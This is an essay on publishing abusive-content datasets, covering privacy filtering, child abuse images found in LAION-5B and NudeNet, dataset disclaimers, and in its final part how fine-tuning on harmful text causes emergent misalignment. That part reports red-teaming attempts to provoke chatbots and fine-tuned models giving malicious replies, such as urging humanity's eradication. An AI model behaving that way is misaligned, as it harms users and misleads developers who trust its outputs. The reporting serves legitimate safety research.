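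Some people whose posts appear in these datasets did nothing wrong. A harassment dataset may include a threat that a woman reposted to show what she receives, or a Black user's harmless joke labeled "hateful".

Dataset makers can publish only the posts' ID numbers instead of their text. Researchers then have to fetch the text from the platform and cannot retrieve deleted posts. This respects deletion better, but the dataset gradually shrinks and later researchers cannot repeat a study exactly. It also does not remove copies people have already downloaded.

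Replacing each username with an arbitrary number is another compromise. Anthropic's red-teaming data includes such numbers for its workers, so users can check whether a few people wrote most of it. About 50 of the roughly 300 workers produced 80% of the attacks. However, many texts by one person, read together, can reveal who that person is.

Developers often remove personal details with pattern matching, because reading every text is too expensive. Ganguli and colleagues found a cluster of 916 attacks that tried to make the models reveal personal information. They wrote a regular expression (a formula describing sequences of characters) for addresses, phone numbers, email addresses, dates of birth and official numbers, and removed every conversation containing a match.

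A pattern like this works well for details with a fixed format. The published pattern matches an address by a two-letter American state code followed by a five-digit postcode, so it would miss an address in Leeds or one with "Illinois" written in full. It matches a date of birth only near a word such as "born". It doesn't cover names, and no pattern could catch a description such as "the only female dentist in our village", which may identify someone as surely as a phone number.

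The filter can also remove too much. It matched some addresses that the model had made up. Ganguli and colleagues removed these as well, which seems sensible because they could not check every match against real people.

Anthropic acknowledges that some personal details may remain in its public dataset of workers' conversations, yet it also states in the documentation that nobody can identify individuals from the dataset. The second statement is too strong if any of the remaining details are real. The workers had agreed that Anthropic might publish their conversations without naming them, but the people mentioned in those conversations had not given consent. Anthropic also kept the unfiltered data and said it would not update the public version, so a person who found their name in the public version could contact the company but had no promise of a correction.

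### Sexual images that are illegal to hold

Researchers in most countries can legally store erotic stories about adults and pay people to label them, even though platforms may not want such stories. Laws on written sexual material about children vary. Photographs and videos of child sexual abuse are illegal to hold almost everywhere, and a warning or a research purpose usually makes no difference. Even accidental possession is a federal crime in the United States, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023).

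Investigators have found such images in two widely used datasets.

| | LAION-5B | NudeNet |
|---|---|---|
| Main use | Training image generators and other image models | Training nudity detectors |
| Contents | Links to about 5.8 billion images, with captions | More than 700,000 images |
| Findings | 3,226 suspected cases of child sexual abuse material, 1,008 confirmed by outside experts | Nearly 680 images of minors known or suspected to be abusive or otherwise harmful, including more than 120 of known victims |
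| Withdrawal | LAION took the dataset down in December 2023 and released a cleaned version in August 2024 | The images are no longer available from Academic Torrents, which had hosted the dataset since 2019 |

The LAION-5B findings come from *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023), where CSAM means child sexual abuse material. Thiel's team at Stanford could not legally look at the images, so they took links that LAION's own classifier had rated as unsafe and sent them to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that compares a fingerprint of each image with those of known abuse images. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which is legally allowed to view such material, checked the matches. The team then found further cases by searching the dataset for images similar to the confirmed ones.

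The true number was probably higher. Many links had stopped working by then, and fingerprint lists contain only images that someone has already reported.

LAION (2024) removed 2,236 links after comparing its records with 16.2 million fingerprints from child protection organisations and a list from Thiel. It calls this an upper bound on links to abuse images known to those organisations, because many of the links were probably dead. The dataset could have contained more abuse images than this, because LAION matched exact fingerprints, which change if someone resizes or re-saves an image. The organisations' own lists produced at most 1,147 matches, so at least 1,089 links, almost half, matched only Thiel's list. Some of those may have been false alarms, but the gap suggests that exact matching alone misses many abuse images.

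The NudeNet case is closer to toxic-content datasets, because developers used it to build moderation tools. *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset*, a 2025 report by the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, describes a method that combined image matching with manual review but did not search for abuse images new to the Centre. About one image in 1,000 was a known or suspected case, a far higher share than in LAION-5B. The methods differed, but a higher share is unsurprising in a collection that drew on pornography sites, just as a search for slurs produces a higher share of hate.

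NudeNet also contained the images themselves, so everyone who downloaded the full dataset had copies. The centre found more than 250 academic works that cited or used NudeNet or a classifier trained on it. Of the 50 it examined, 13 had used the dataset and 29 had used the classifier. Removing the images from one website does not delete those researchers' copies, and each remaining copy keeps images of the victims' abuse in circulation.

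Automatic filters can't yet remove every picture of a child from a dataset. CISPA, a German research centre for information security, reports that a team including its researcher Cretu found current detection methods too inaccurate for this, since even a small error rate leaves many pictures of children in a dataset of billions of images.

### Open release or restricted access

LAION argues that open datasets are safer because anyone can inspect them, and Thiel's audit supports this. Outsiders can't check training data that companies keep secret, so a lack of reports of abuse images in that data is not evidence that it contains none. Ganguli and colleagues released their red-teaming data partly for similar reasons. They also noted that the crowd workers alone had cost at least $60,000, more than many research groups could pay.

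But an open dataset can go unchecked for years. NudeNet was public for about six years before the Canadian centre reported its findings. According to 404 Media, a user reported a suspicious LAION-5B entry in August 2022 and received no response from the dataset's engineers until March 2023. LAION complains that it learned of Thiel's findings from a journalist only a day before publication. A clear way to report problems, which the Canadian centre recommends, would have helped both the user and LAION.

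Mistakes in openly released datasets are also hard to undo. Copies of LAION-5B were already circulating when LAION withdrew it, and people could have found the links to illegal images by comparing those copies with a corrected version. LAION therefore removed tens of millions of other links at the same time, to hide which ones led to illegal images. Thiel told 404 Media that websites should stop hosting the LAION datasets altogether, though he saw a possible case for keeping some copies for research.

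Auditors can work without a dataset being public. Dataset makers can have a child protection organisation check images before release and give independent researchers access to abusive text under an agreement. *SoUnD Framework* (Díaz, Dev and colleagues, 2023) lists limited access, special licences and not using a dataset at all among the possible responses to an audit. LAION now asks people who download its cleaned dataset to give their affiliation and agree to use it for research.

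Restricting access to a dataset excludes some legitimate researchers, and whoever controls access could turn away critics. These drawbacks probably outweigh the privacy benefit for handwritten test sentences that aren't about real people. Restricted access seems the better default for posts that attack named people, because the dataset maker then knows who has a copy and can ask them all to delete a post when its author or target objects.

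## What dataset disclaimers say and what they can achieve

Dataset makers who publish abusive text without checking who downloads it often attach a disclaimer. They use it to warn readers about the content, say they don't endorse it, report known flaws or limit how people may use the data.

### Five kinds of disclaimer

| Kind | Harm it addresses | Harm it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Content warning | Distress to people who would otherwise meet the texts unprepared | Biased labels, misuse, and harm to the people whom the posts attack |
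| Denial of endorsement | The impression that the publisher agrees with the texts | Every effect of the texts on their targets and on models trained on them |
| Report of known bias | Wrongly flagged posts and missed abuse, if developers act on the report | Distress, deliberate misuse, and biases that nobody has found yet |
| Limit on use | Misuse by people who are willing to follow instructions | Deliberate misuse, and bias in the permitted uses |
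| Enforceable condition, such as a licence or access check | Misuse by people whom the publisher can refuse or take to court | Biased labels, and misuse by anyone the publisher can't trace |

A content warning does not help someone when a classifier deletes their harmless post. Training is also unaffected if the publisher states that it does not endorse the texts, or condemns them, because the training software loads the texts and labels but not the accompanying document.

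A stated limit on use is only a request unless ignoring it has consequences. But even a licence on a toxic-content dataset may be less enforceable than it looks. Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Data Provenance Initiative*, point out that a dataset licence relies on the creators holding copyright in the data, which depends on where the data came from and what they added. The creators of a collection of other people's tweets might hold copyright only in the selection and the labels.

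### OpenAI's one-line warning

Markov and colleagues warn above the abstract of their paper on OpenAI's moderation system that "some content may contain racism, sexuality, or other harmful language." They presumably meant sexual content, but the wording lists sexuality as a kind of harmful language. This is awkward in a paper about a classifier that could give a text a higher hate score because it contained the word "gay".

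They disclosed that bias near the end, among the limitations, and added in a later passage on broader impacts that such classifiers can produce disproportionate false positives on text about groups that are often targets of hate. The abstract, where they promise "high-quality content classifiers that outperform off-the-shelf models", mentions neither problem. A developer who read only the first page would see a warning that the paper might be upsetting but would not learn that the classifier might wrongly flag posts about gay people.

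The disclosure is better than most. It identifies two words that raise scores ("gay" and "her"), gives a likely cause and states that the attempted repair did not fully work. A developer could therefore test the classifier on harmless texts containing those words. Error rates would have made the disclosure more useful. A developer who knew the false positive rate for texts containing "gay" could decide whether to send such texts to human reviewers.

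### What data statements and datasheets ask

Two proposals from 2018 would make such disclosures routine. Bender and Friedman's *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* proposes a data statement for every language dataset. The statement covers why the texts were chosen, which language variety they are in, who wrote them and in what situation, and who annotated them. The paper recommends publishing the full statement in the paper that introduces the dataset and a summary of 60 to 100 words in every later paper that uses the data. Anyone who builds a dataset from older ones should attach the older statements.

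Bender and Friedman's first worked example of a data statement covers about 19,000 tweets labelled by Waseem and Hovy and, in a second project, by Waseem. They noted in it that some search terms came from feminist Facebook groups, and that the researchers also collected the timelines of some prolific users of those terms. A reader could have suspected from this that a few users dominated the hateful tweets, as Arango and colleagues confirmed in 2019. But Bender and Friedman wrote the statement, with help from the dataset's makers, about two years after the data came out, so people who used the dataset early did not have this warning.

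Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) based *Datasheets for Datasets* on a practice in electronics, where every component comes with a sheet describing its characteristics and recommended uses. Their datasheet is a list of questions about a dataset's purpose, contents, collection, labelling, uses, distribution and maintenance. Dataset makers have to state whether the content might offend or cause anxiety, which tasks people should not use the data for, and how to contact the owner.

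The two forms ask different things about annotators and their instructions.

| Topic | Data statement | Datasheet |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators | Age, gender, race or ethnicity, native language, socioeconomic status, relevant training | Type of worker, such as students or crowd workers, and pay |
| People who wrote the guidelines | The same details as for annotators | No question |
| Labelling instructions | No question | A general description of the labelling, but not the wording |
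| Annotators' beliefs | No question | No question |
| Unsuitable uses | No question | A direct question |

A dataset maker could complete both forms and still leave out annotators' beliefs, which Sap and colleagues measured, and the layout of the questions, which Kern and colleagues varied. Both strongly influence the labels. Makers could supply much of this missing information by publishing the complete guidelines with screenshots of the task.

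### Anthropic's datasheet

Ganguli and colleagues used the questions from Gebru and colleagues to document Anthropic's red-teaming conversations. Their warning lists the upsetting topics, including discriminatory language, abuse and self-harm, and asks people to stay within their own tolerance. They also recommend setting time limits and taking breaks before reading a lot of the data, and state that the views in it are not those of Anthropic or its employees.

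The dataset's documentation warns that people could use the data to train models that give more harmful replies, and says it "should not be used for that purpose". It also warns against treating the data as a complete list of possible harms, and limits its use to research and to building classifiers that detect harmful replies.

The datasheet does not enforce these limits, and anyone can download the data from GitHub. Ganguli and colleagues left out the original list's question about a licence or terms of use. Anthropic hosts the dataset but does not maintain it, so the datasheet may not reflect problems that others discover.

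At least one answer is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. Ganguli and colleagues answered that nobody had already used the dataset for a task, but they describe training a model to score how harmless a reply is, using workers' choices between pairs of replies in these conversations. Gebru and colleagues caution that a datasheet does not verify a dataset's contents, and nobody has to check the answers before publication.

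Other important facts appear in the paper but not in the datasheet. The researchers never defined "harmful" for the workers who chose the more harmful of two replies. Of the 115 workers who completed a demographic survey, 94 were white and 10 were Black. The datasheet lists the crowd-work platform each worker came from, but includes nothing about their race, gender or age.

### Why Anthropic released the data

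Before publication, Ganguli and colleagues listed the harms it could cause. People could use the conversations to train harmful agents, find weaknesses in deployed systems, or embarrass Anthropic by picking out the worst replies. Readers could find the material distressing, and the filter for personal details could make mistakes.

They also gave several reasons in favour:

- Openness would help other researchers learn about safety failures sooner.
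- Researchers could use the data to build safety classifiers and to study or automate red teaming.
- An earlier public dataset of attacks on dialogue agents had proved useful, and theirs was about ten times larger and covered more capable models.
- Few others could afford to repeat the work. With engineering and computing included, it had cost at least ten times as much as the crowd workers alone.

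Ganguli and colleagues concluded that the benefit to researchers would probably exceed the harm. The academic experts and three company representatives they consulted mostly agreed. But the team also wrote that they had made the decision "in a vacuum", had probably missed the views of other disciplines and the public, and would have preferred a neutral forum.

None of these reasons depends on people obeying the datasheet. Ganguli and colleagues cite GPT-4chan, a model an independent researcher trained on posts from a notoriously racist message board, as evidence that developers can easily build harmful models from public data. The example supports release to some extent, because someone who wants such a model doesn't need Anthropic's conversations. It also shows that the misuse they asked people to avoid was realistic. Their list includes no estimate of how likely any harm was, so outsiders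 can't easily check how they weighed the harms against the benefits.

### Four conditions for a disclaimer to work

A disclaimer prevents harm only if the user reads it, it names the real risk, it stays with the data when people copy it, and the user follows it. If each condition held 60% of the time, independently of the others, all four would hold in only about 13% of cases.

#### Whether users read it

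*Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) examined 24,065 datasets that were on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing datasets and models, in March 2023. Only 30.9% had any text in their dataset card, the page that describes a dataset. Those datasets received 95.0% of all downloads, but download counts don't show whether people read the cards.

Developers are least likely to read documentation carefully when they download many datasets together. Mahari and colleagues audited 44 collections used to fine-tune language models, containing 1,858 datasets in total. One collection, the Flan Collection, had 450. At ten minutes each, reading 450 datasheets would take 75 hours. The researchers built a tool that summarises the datasets a developer has chosen, but the information they describe includes languages, topics, sources and licences, not known biases.

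#### Whether it names the real risk

Dataset makers write little about bias. In the cards for the 100 most downloaded datasets that had them, the section on social impact, biases and other limitations made up 2.1% of the text. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) examined 321 cards and found that only 9% had this section at least partly filled in. Some entries do not discuss risk. In one example that Yang and colleagues give under "social impact", the makers of a Spanish dataset say they hope it will help other people's research.

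Dataset makers often lack the information to write a fuller disclaimer. Gebru and colleagues accept that nobody can anticipate every use of a dataset, and that finding a bias often requires demographic details the makers don't have. Some biases are found only after publication. Davidson and colleagues released their dataset of tweets in 2017 and reported its dialect bias in 2019, so a 2017 disclaimer could have described the bias only if they had looked for it before release.

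Dataset makers may also be inclined to withhold information because a frank datasheet can create legal risks for their employer. When Gebru and colleagues tested their datasheet questions with product teams at two large technology companies, the teams tended to avoid legal and ethical questions that were grouped in one section. The researchers therefore spread these questions across the datasheet and, on lawyers' advice, replaced direct questions about legal compliance with factual ones. This probably produces more answers, but readers have to search several sections to find all the risks.

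#### Whether it survives copying

Licence audits are the best available indication of what happens to disclaimers when people reuse data. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) follows datasets into models and then into applications. It focuses on permissive licences, which allow almost any use as long as people pass on the licence text and copyright notice.

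Of 1,015 datasets labelled as permissively licensed, 96.5% lacked the licence text, so people who copied them had no text to pass on. Only about 23 (2.3%) had both the text and a copyright notice. About 28% of the models trained on these datasets kept the dataset's notice, though this figure is imprecise because so few datasets qualified. Only about 6% of the applications that used fully documented models kept the model's notice.

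Restrictive licence terms seem to be passed on no more reliably. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, found that only 20.7% of models trained on datasets with non-commercial licences had a licence of the same type. Among applications built on models with AI-specific licences that restrict particular uses, only 0.4% had that type of licence.

A dataset's terms can also change before anyone trains a model on it, when someone uploads it to a new site. Mahari and colleagues found that 66% of the Hugging Face licences they analysed were in a different category from the author's own licence, often a more permissive one.

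These audits tracked licences in datasets generally, not warnings in toxic-content datasets. But content warnings and reports of bias probably disappear at least as often as licence notices, because people who copy data are usually legally required to keep only the licence notices.

#### Whether users comply

Complying with a content warning means avoiding the material or preparing for it. Bridgland, Jones and Bellet (2024) combined the results of 12 studies in *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings* and found little evidence that readers do either. In the table, the number of studies behind each result comes from *Caution*, a summary by the Association for Psychological Science, and the effects come from the Australian website Life in Mind's summary of a 2022 preprint, *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings*.

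| Outcome | Studies | Effect of a warning, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety before seeing the material | 5 | 0.43 |
| Distress after seeing it | 9 | 0.02 |
| Avoiding the material | 5 | 0.06 |
| Understanding the material | 3 | 0.06 |

If anxiety scores were roughly normally distributed, there would be about a 62% chance that a randomly chosen person who had received a warning was more anxious beforehand than a randomly chosen person who had not. For distress afterwards, the chance would be about 51%, close to the 50% expected if warnings made no difference.

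Warnings can attract readers. The British Psychological Society's *Do trigger warnings work as intended?* (2023) reports that in one of the studies, people were more likely to choose articles that carried a warning. Flinders University's *Curiosity killed the trigger warning* (2025) describes a study of 261 people aged 17 to 25 who kept a diary for a week. Nearly 90% of those who saw a warning still looked at the content, and people with more symptoms of trauma, anxiety or depression were no more likely to avoid it. The diaries had no comparison group without warnings, so they can't show how many people looked because of the warning.

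These studies tested ordinary readers, not annotators or developers who may see thousands of abusive texts. The experiments also didn't measure another benefit of warnings, which is that they let annotators turn down a job knowing what it involves. Bridgland still gives warnings in her own classes, but tells students that the warnings won't change their reactions and encourages them to manage those reactions. Anthropic's advice about breaks and time limits is closer to this approach than OpenAI's single line, although nobody has shown that it reduces distress among people who use the dataset.

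There is less evidence on whether people obey limits on use. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (2024) examined licences that forbid harmful uses of AI and found that nearly all the restrictions simply prohibit a use. Almost all the licences have clauses on discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law. A publisher can't enforce such a clause without finding out what users are doing, and *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) calls for new ways to track this.

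Such terms are also rare for datasets. *The AI Community Building the Future?* (2024) found that 72% of datasets on Hugging Face had no licence. In the 2025 audit by Jewitt and colleagues, only 8,323 of 364,917 datasets, or about 2%, had an AI-specific licence.

Even a good licence may not be able to restrict training. In the United States, developers often argue that training a model is fair use, an exception that allows some uses of copyrighted material without permission. The 2026 audit by Jewitt and colleagues cites two 2025 cases with different outcomes. If a court accepts the argument, a developer who ignores a dataset's licence may not have infringed its copyright.

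### Whether a disclaimer can help without preventing misuse

Defenders of disclaimers can accept most of this evidence and reply that preventing misuse is too strict a test. A disclaimer can help careful users and make it clearer who is responsible for a harm, even if it doesn't stop anyone who intends to misuse the dataset.

The point about careful users is strong for reports of bias, because most developers don't want their classifier to flag harmless posts and so have a reason to act on a specific report. Suppose one platform learns from a report that reclaimed slurs are labeled as hateful in its training data. It has annotators relabel those posts, which reduces its false positive rate on posts in African American English from 5% to 3%. It would then wrongly flag 20,000 fewer posts for every million harmless ones in that variety. The report would be worth the few hours spent writing it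 even if 99 other platforms ignored it. A vague statement that the data "may contain biases" would not help even the careful platform, because its developers wouldn't know what to check.

A published report also makes it harder for a company to claim that it could not have known about a flaw. Users and regulators can cite the report and ask why the company did nothing, but this works only if someone has the power to demand an answer. Disclosure can also wrongly shift responsibility from the dataset maker to users. The maker could describe a known bias and leave every user to deal with it, when correcting the labels once would take less work and be more reliable.

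Publishers may also use documentation to make a poor dataset look responsible. *The Dataset Nutrition Label (2nd Gen)* (2022), which describes a short label modelled on those for food, calls this "ethics-washing". Its authors believe that people can't misuse the current version of the label this way, but might be able to misuse later ones.

Writing a datasheet may help dataset makers before anyone else reads it. Gebru and colleagues mainly wanted dataset makers to think about their choices, and they advise reading all the questions before collecting any data. A team that has to describe its annotators might notice that nobody on the project speaks African American English while there is still time to recruit someone who does. This benefit doesn't depend on any of the four premises, but it disappears if the team fills in the datasheet the week before publication. Gebru and colleagues report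 experience with product teams but no measured improvement in datasets, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

### Restricting access and removing the worst items

Checking applicants before giving them access to a dataset addresses some of the weaknesses of disclaimers. Applicants have to see the terms at least once, and the publisher can refuse people who won't explain what they want the data for. The publisher also has a list of users, so it can tell them when someone discovers a bias. However, applicants can still lie or pass copies on, and the check doesn't correct the labels.

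These advantages depend on doing the check before release. The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* describes how the datasets DukeMTMC and MS-Celeb-1M stayed in circulation after their creators withdrew them. Hundreds of papers relied on systems trained on data of this kind. The report considers having an independent organisation look after a dataset throughout its life, but notes that such work is hard to fund and earns researchers little recognition.

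Removing an item before publication is the only one of these measures that needs no cooperation from users, such as reading a notice or keeping a promise, because every copy of the public dataset lacks the item. Ganguli and colleagues removed conversations that matched their filter for personal details. They lost little by doing so, because a classifier can recognise a harmful reply without telephone numbers.

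Removing the most abusive texts would do more damage to a dataset. A classifier can't easily learn to recognise threats from a dataset without them, and threats are among the hardest examples to collect.

A dataset maker could instead publish milder texts openly and keep the most severe ones behind an access check. Anthropic could have tried this, because its dataset includes an automatic harmlessness score for each conversation. Ganguli and colleagues acknowledge that the scores are noisy, so people would have needed to check the conversations near the cutoff. Anthropic published the scores with all the conversations, which helps careful users leave out the worst ones but also helps others find them quickly.

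Neither measure works well against biased labels. Deleting every post that annotators from different groups labelled differently would remove the evidence of disagreement along with the mistakes. A specific report of known errors is more useful here, because it at least lets users measure the bias in their own classifiers.

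## Dialogue agents trained to imitate harmful text

Abusive text that is useful for training an abuse detector can do harm when a developer uses it to train a dialogue agent, a language model that converses with users. The agent can learn to write abusive text itself.

### How dropping the label changes what a model learns

Developers usually build a dialogue agent in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across a huge collection of text. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to reproduce the replies in example conversations. Models read and write in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and fine-tuning minimises

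*L* = −Σₜ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁),

where *x* is the prompt, *y*ₜ is the reply's token number *t*, and *p* is the probability the model gives that token. A token with a probability of 1% adds 4.6 to the total, and one with a probability of 50% adds only 0.7. Training therefore makes the example replies more probable, and nothing in the formula depends on whether a reply is kind or cruel.

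Suppose a dataset contains the post "Women can't park" with the label "sexist". A developer could train a language model on it in at least four ways.

| Use | Text the model receives | Text it learns to produce |
|---|---|---|
| Detector | Women can't park. | Sexist |
| Imitation without the label | Is my sister a good driver? | Women can't park. |
| Labelled example | The next post is sexist. | Women can't park. |
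| Good reply | Women can't park. | Plenty of women park well, and plenty of men don't. |

Annotators' labels have no effect on a dialogue agent trained to imitate a post, even if every annotator called the post sexist, because the labels appear in neither the prompt nor the reply. It is easy to leave the labels out by mistake, since datasets usually store them in a separate column and a script that collects only the text misses them.

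The effect of training on abusive conversations also depends on which speaker the agent learns to imitate. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) calculated the loss only on the agent's replies, so their models did not learn to reproduce what users had written. Under this method, an abusive message from the user serves only as context, but an agent trained to produce the harasser's messages would learn to harass.

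Models can also copy abuse from a prompt without any fine-tuning. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) found that models with only pretraining tended to answer offensive prompts with toxic text, sometimes with a toxicity score above 98%. Versions fine-tuned to follow instructions gave toxic replies much less often, but still produced some.

Turning a finished dialogue agent into a detector also carries a risk, though a smaller one. *Alleviating the Fear of Losing Alignment in LLM Fine-tuning* (2025) confirms earlier findings that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training even when the data contains nothing harmful. One of the five datasets used in its experiments was for toxicity detection and had 5,082 training prompts. A company that turns its dialogue agent into a detector should therefore fine-tune a separate copy and not let users chat with that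 copy.

### Tay, Bot-Adversarial Dialogue and GPT-4chan

Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot, in March 2016 and withdrew it within about a day because it had posted racist and sexist messages. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack by users. Press reports described people telling Tay to repeat their words, which it could do without learning anything. Microsoft did not publish the training details or a count of the offensive posts, so Tay is weak evidence about what a model learns from abusive text.

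*Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (2020) introduced Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, a dataset of conversations in which people tried to provoke chatbots into offensive replies.

The 2020 work used the dataset to compare two kinds of protection. In a two-stage system, a separate safety classifier flagged unsafe messages, and the chatbot responded to them by changing the subject, for example by asking whether the user wanted to talk about something else. In a "baked-in" system, the chatbot itself learned to change the subject without a separate classifier. The researchers tested both on adversarial conversations and published failures as well as successes. In some failures, the two-stage system answered a provocation as if it were an ordinary question.

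GPT-4chan (2022) is a clearer case of imitation than Tay, because its training is public. Yannic Kilcher, an independent researcher, fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, on about three and a half years of posts from 4chan's "Politically Incorrect" board. He reported that bots running the model posted about 15,000 messages on the board in a day. The evidence that the model was abusive came from its posts and his description, not from a measured rate of abuse. His benchmarks covered general abilities and truthfulness, and on one truthfulness test the model did better than the original GPT-J. A developer who looked only at those scores might have considered the model an improvement.

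### When narrow training causes broad misbehaviour

An agent trained on sexist replies is likely to make sexist remarks. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning can also cause harmful replies on subjects that never came up in training, an effect they named emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with insecure code, and the model then sometimes gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. According to Domingues and colleagues, it suggested violence as a way to make quick money and called for the eradication of humanity.

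They also fine-tuned a model on insecure code that users requested for an educational purpose, and this did not cause the broader misbehaviour. Giordani (2025) points out in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* that the answers in the two datasets were identical and only the requests differed. The context of a harmful text can therefore change what a model learns from it. By analogy, a sexist remark that a teacher requested as an example may be less damaging to train on than the same remark offered as sincere advice, but this experiment tested only code.

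Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) extended the result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with a correct, an obviously wrong and a subtly wrong answer to each question. They fine-tuned models on each set of answers and tested them on 44 prompts from the earlier work, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. Every set of wrong answers caused broad misbehaviour, while the sets of correct answers did not. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong ones.

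When good and bad data were mixed in training sets of 6,000 examples, misbehaviour appeared once 25% of the health answers were wrong, whereas for code it appeared once 75% of the examples were insecure. A developer who accidentally includes a few hundred bad replies may therefore see no change in such tests, though the model may have changed internally.

Training on wrong answers can also make a model abusive. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on between 10 and 1,000 wrong answers to trivia questions. The most toxic version, trained on 800 examples, had an average Perspective toxicity score of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1.

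Domingues and colleagues measured abusive replies and discrimination separately. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and tested each on about 400 items per behaviour. The datasets included insecure code, bad financial advice and wrong mathematics, but none was specifically about abuse. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers.

The shift is the change in the rate of abusive replies as a share of the possible increase. If a model gave abusive replies to 10% of the test prompts before training, a shift of 0.31 would raise that to about 38%. The table gives each model's average over the 13 datasets.

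| Model | Shift in abusive replies | Shift in discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The control models barely changed, so most of the shifts were caused by the bad answers, not by fine-tuning in general. The size of the effect is less certain. Ministral also lost about 6.7 percentage points on tests of ability, which may explain some of its bad replies. Each combination of model and dataset had only one training run, and other language models judged the replies.

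The two newest models changed least, but this doesn't show that newer models are generally safe. Qwen3.8-27B may have changed less because the fine-tuning method left most of its attention-like parts untouched.

The eight questions that most researchers use to test for misalignment can also miss discrimination. Models trained on insecure code gave no misaligned answers to these questions, yet their average shift in discrimination was 0.18. Developers who worry about bias therefore need to test for it directly.

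Researchers disagree about the role of model size. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), a replication based on more than a million replies, found consistent emergent misalignment only in models with more than 200 billion parameters. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with size, but all their models were smaller than that. The replication also found that models mastered the training task before they began to misbehave elsewhere. Stopping training early might therefore avoid the problem when the task is writing code, but it would not help if the task were writing abuse.

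### Competing explanations

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause inside GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features that each respond to a particular pattern. They selected the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, that became most active after training on bad answers, then strengthened or weakened each one to see whether the model's behaviour changed.

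The most influential feature, which the researchers called the "toxic persona", responded strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give malicious replies, and weakening it reduced such replies in the fine-tuned models. The researchers suggest that the model learns about many kinds of character during pretraining, and that training on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give such advice, along with their other habits.

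This feature could also serve as an early warning. It became more active when only 5% of the training answers were bad, a level at which the behaviour tests detected no misalignment.

Giordani proposes that fine-tuning wears away a model's earlier training as a helpful assistant. He compared three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B: the pretrained model, the assistant made from it, and that assistant after training on insecure code. The third version assigned harmful replies a probability similar to the pretrained model's, and its internal activity in the later layers had also moved back towards that of the pretrained model.

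One of OpenAI's experiments is evidence against the simplest version of this account. A version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests became about as misaligned after fine-tuning as the ordinary version, even though it had no such training to lose. But it had still been trained to act as an assistant, so fine-tuning could have weakened that more general training.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that the model takes on a new character. They found that a test question was more likely to produce an evil reply if the original model represented it similarly to the training data. The correlation between a question's distance from the training data and evil replies averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. By contrast, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports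 that blocking a small set of persona-related directions during fine-tuning cut misaligned replies from 27.7% to zero.

These accounts lead to different precautions for abusive data. If similarity matters, developers should look for harm mainly in conversations that resemble the training posts, such as arguments about immigration. If a persona is responsible, they should also check unrelated subjects, such as medical advice. Until researchers settle the question, checking both kinds of conversation is safer.

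### Whether abusive text has the same effect

Most of this evidence concerns insecure code, bad advice or wrong answers. None of the experiments above fine-tuned a modern dialogue agent on a hate speech dataset and then tested it on unrelated subjects. A few results come closer to such a test, but they are mixed.

Giordani compared how the pretrained model and the assistant processed insecure code and a set of toxic chat replies. The main internal difference between the two models on toxic replies closely matched the second-largest difference on insecure code. This suggests that the assistant resists both through partly shared mechanisms. If so, training it to be abusive could weaken other protections too, but Giordani did not test this prediction by fine-tuning a model on the toxic replies.

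Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, trained models on unpleasant human-written text. They searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated harmful persona features. Many of these were about villains, domination and coercive control. A language model then turned the documents into two kinds of training data. For the first, it removed web clutter but kept the content, tone and meaning. For the second, it used each document only as inspiration for a new question and answer.

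| Training data for Gemma 3 27B | Highest rate of misaligned replies | Incoherent replies at that setting |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written documents, cleaned up | 4.6% | 32.1% |
| Machine-written answers inspired by those documents | 10.4% | 9.6% |
| Machine-written answers inspired by random documents | 4.0% | Similar to the row above |

The human-written text mostly made the model incoherent. Training on machine-written answers on the same themes caused clearer misbehaviour, but much less than training on bad medical advice, which made 35% of the same model's replies misaligned. The experiment could not separate the effect of machine-written phrasing from that of the question-and-answer format.

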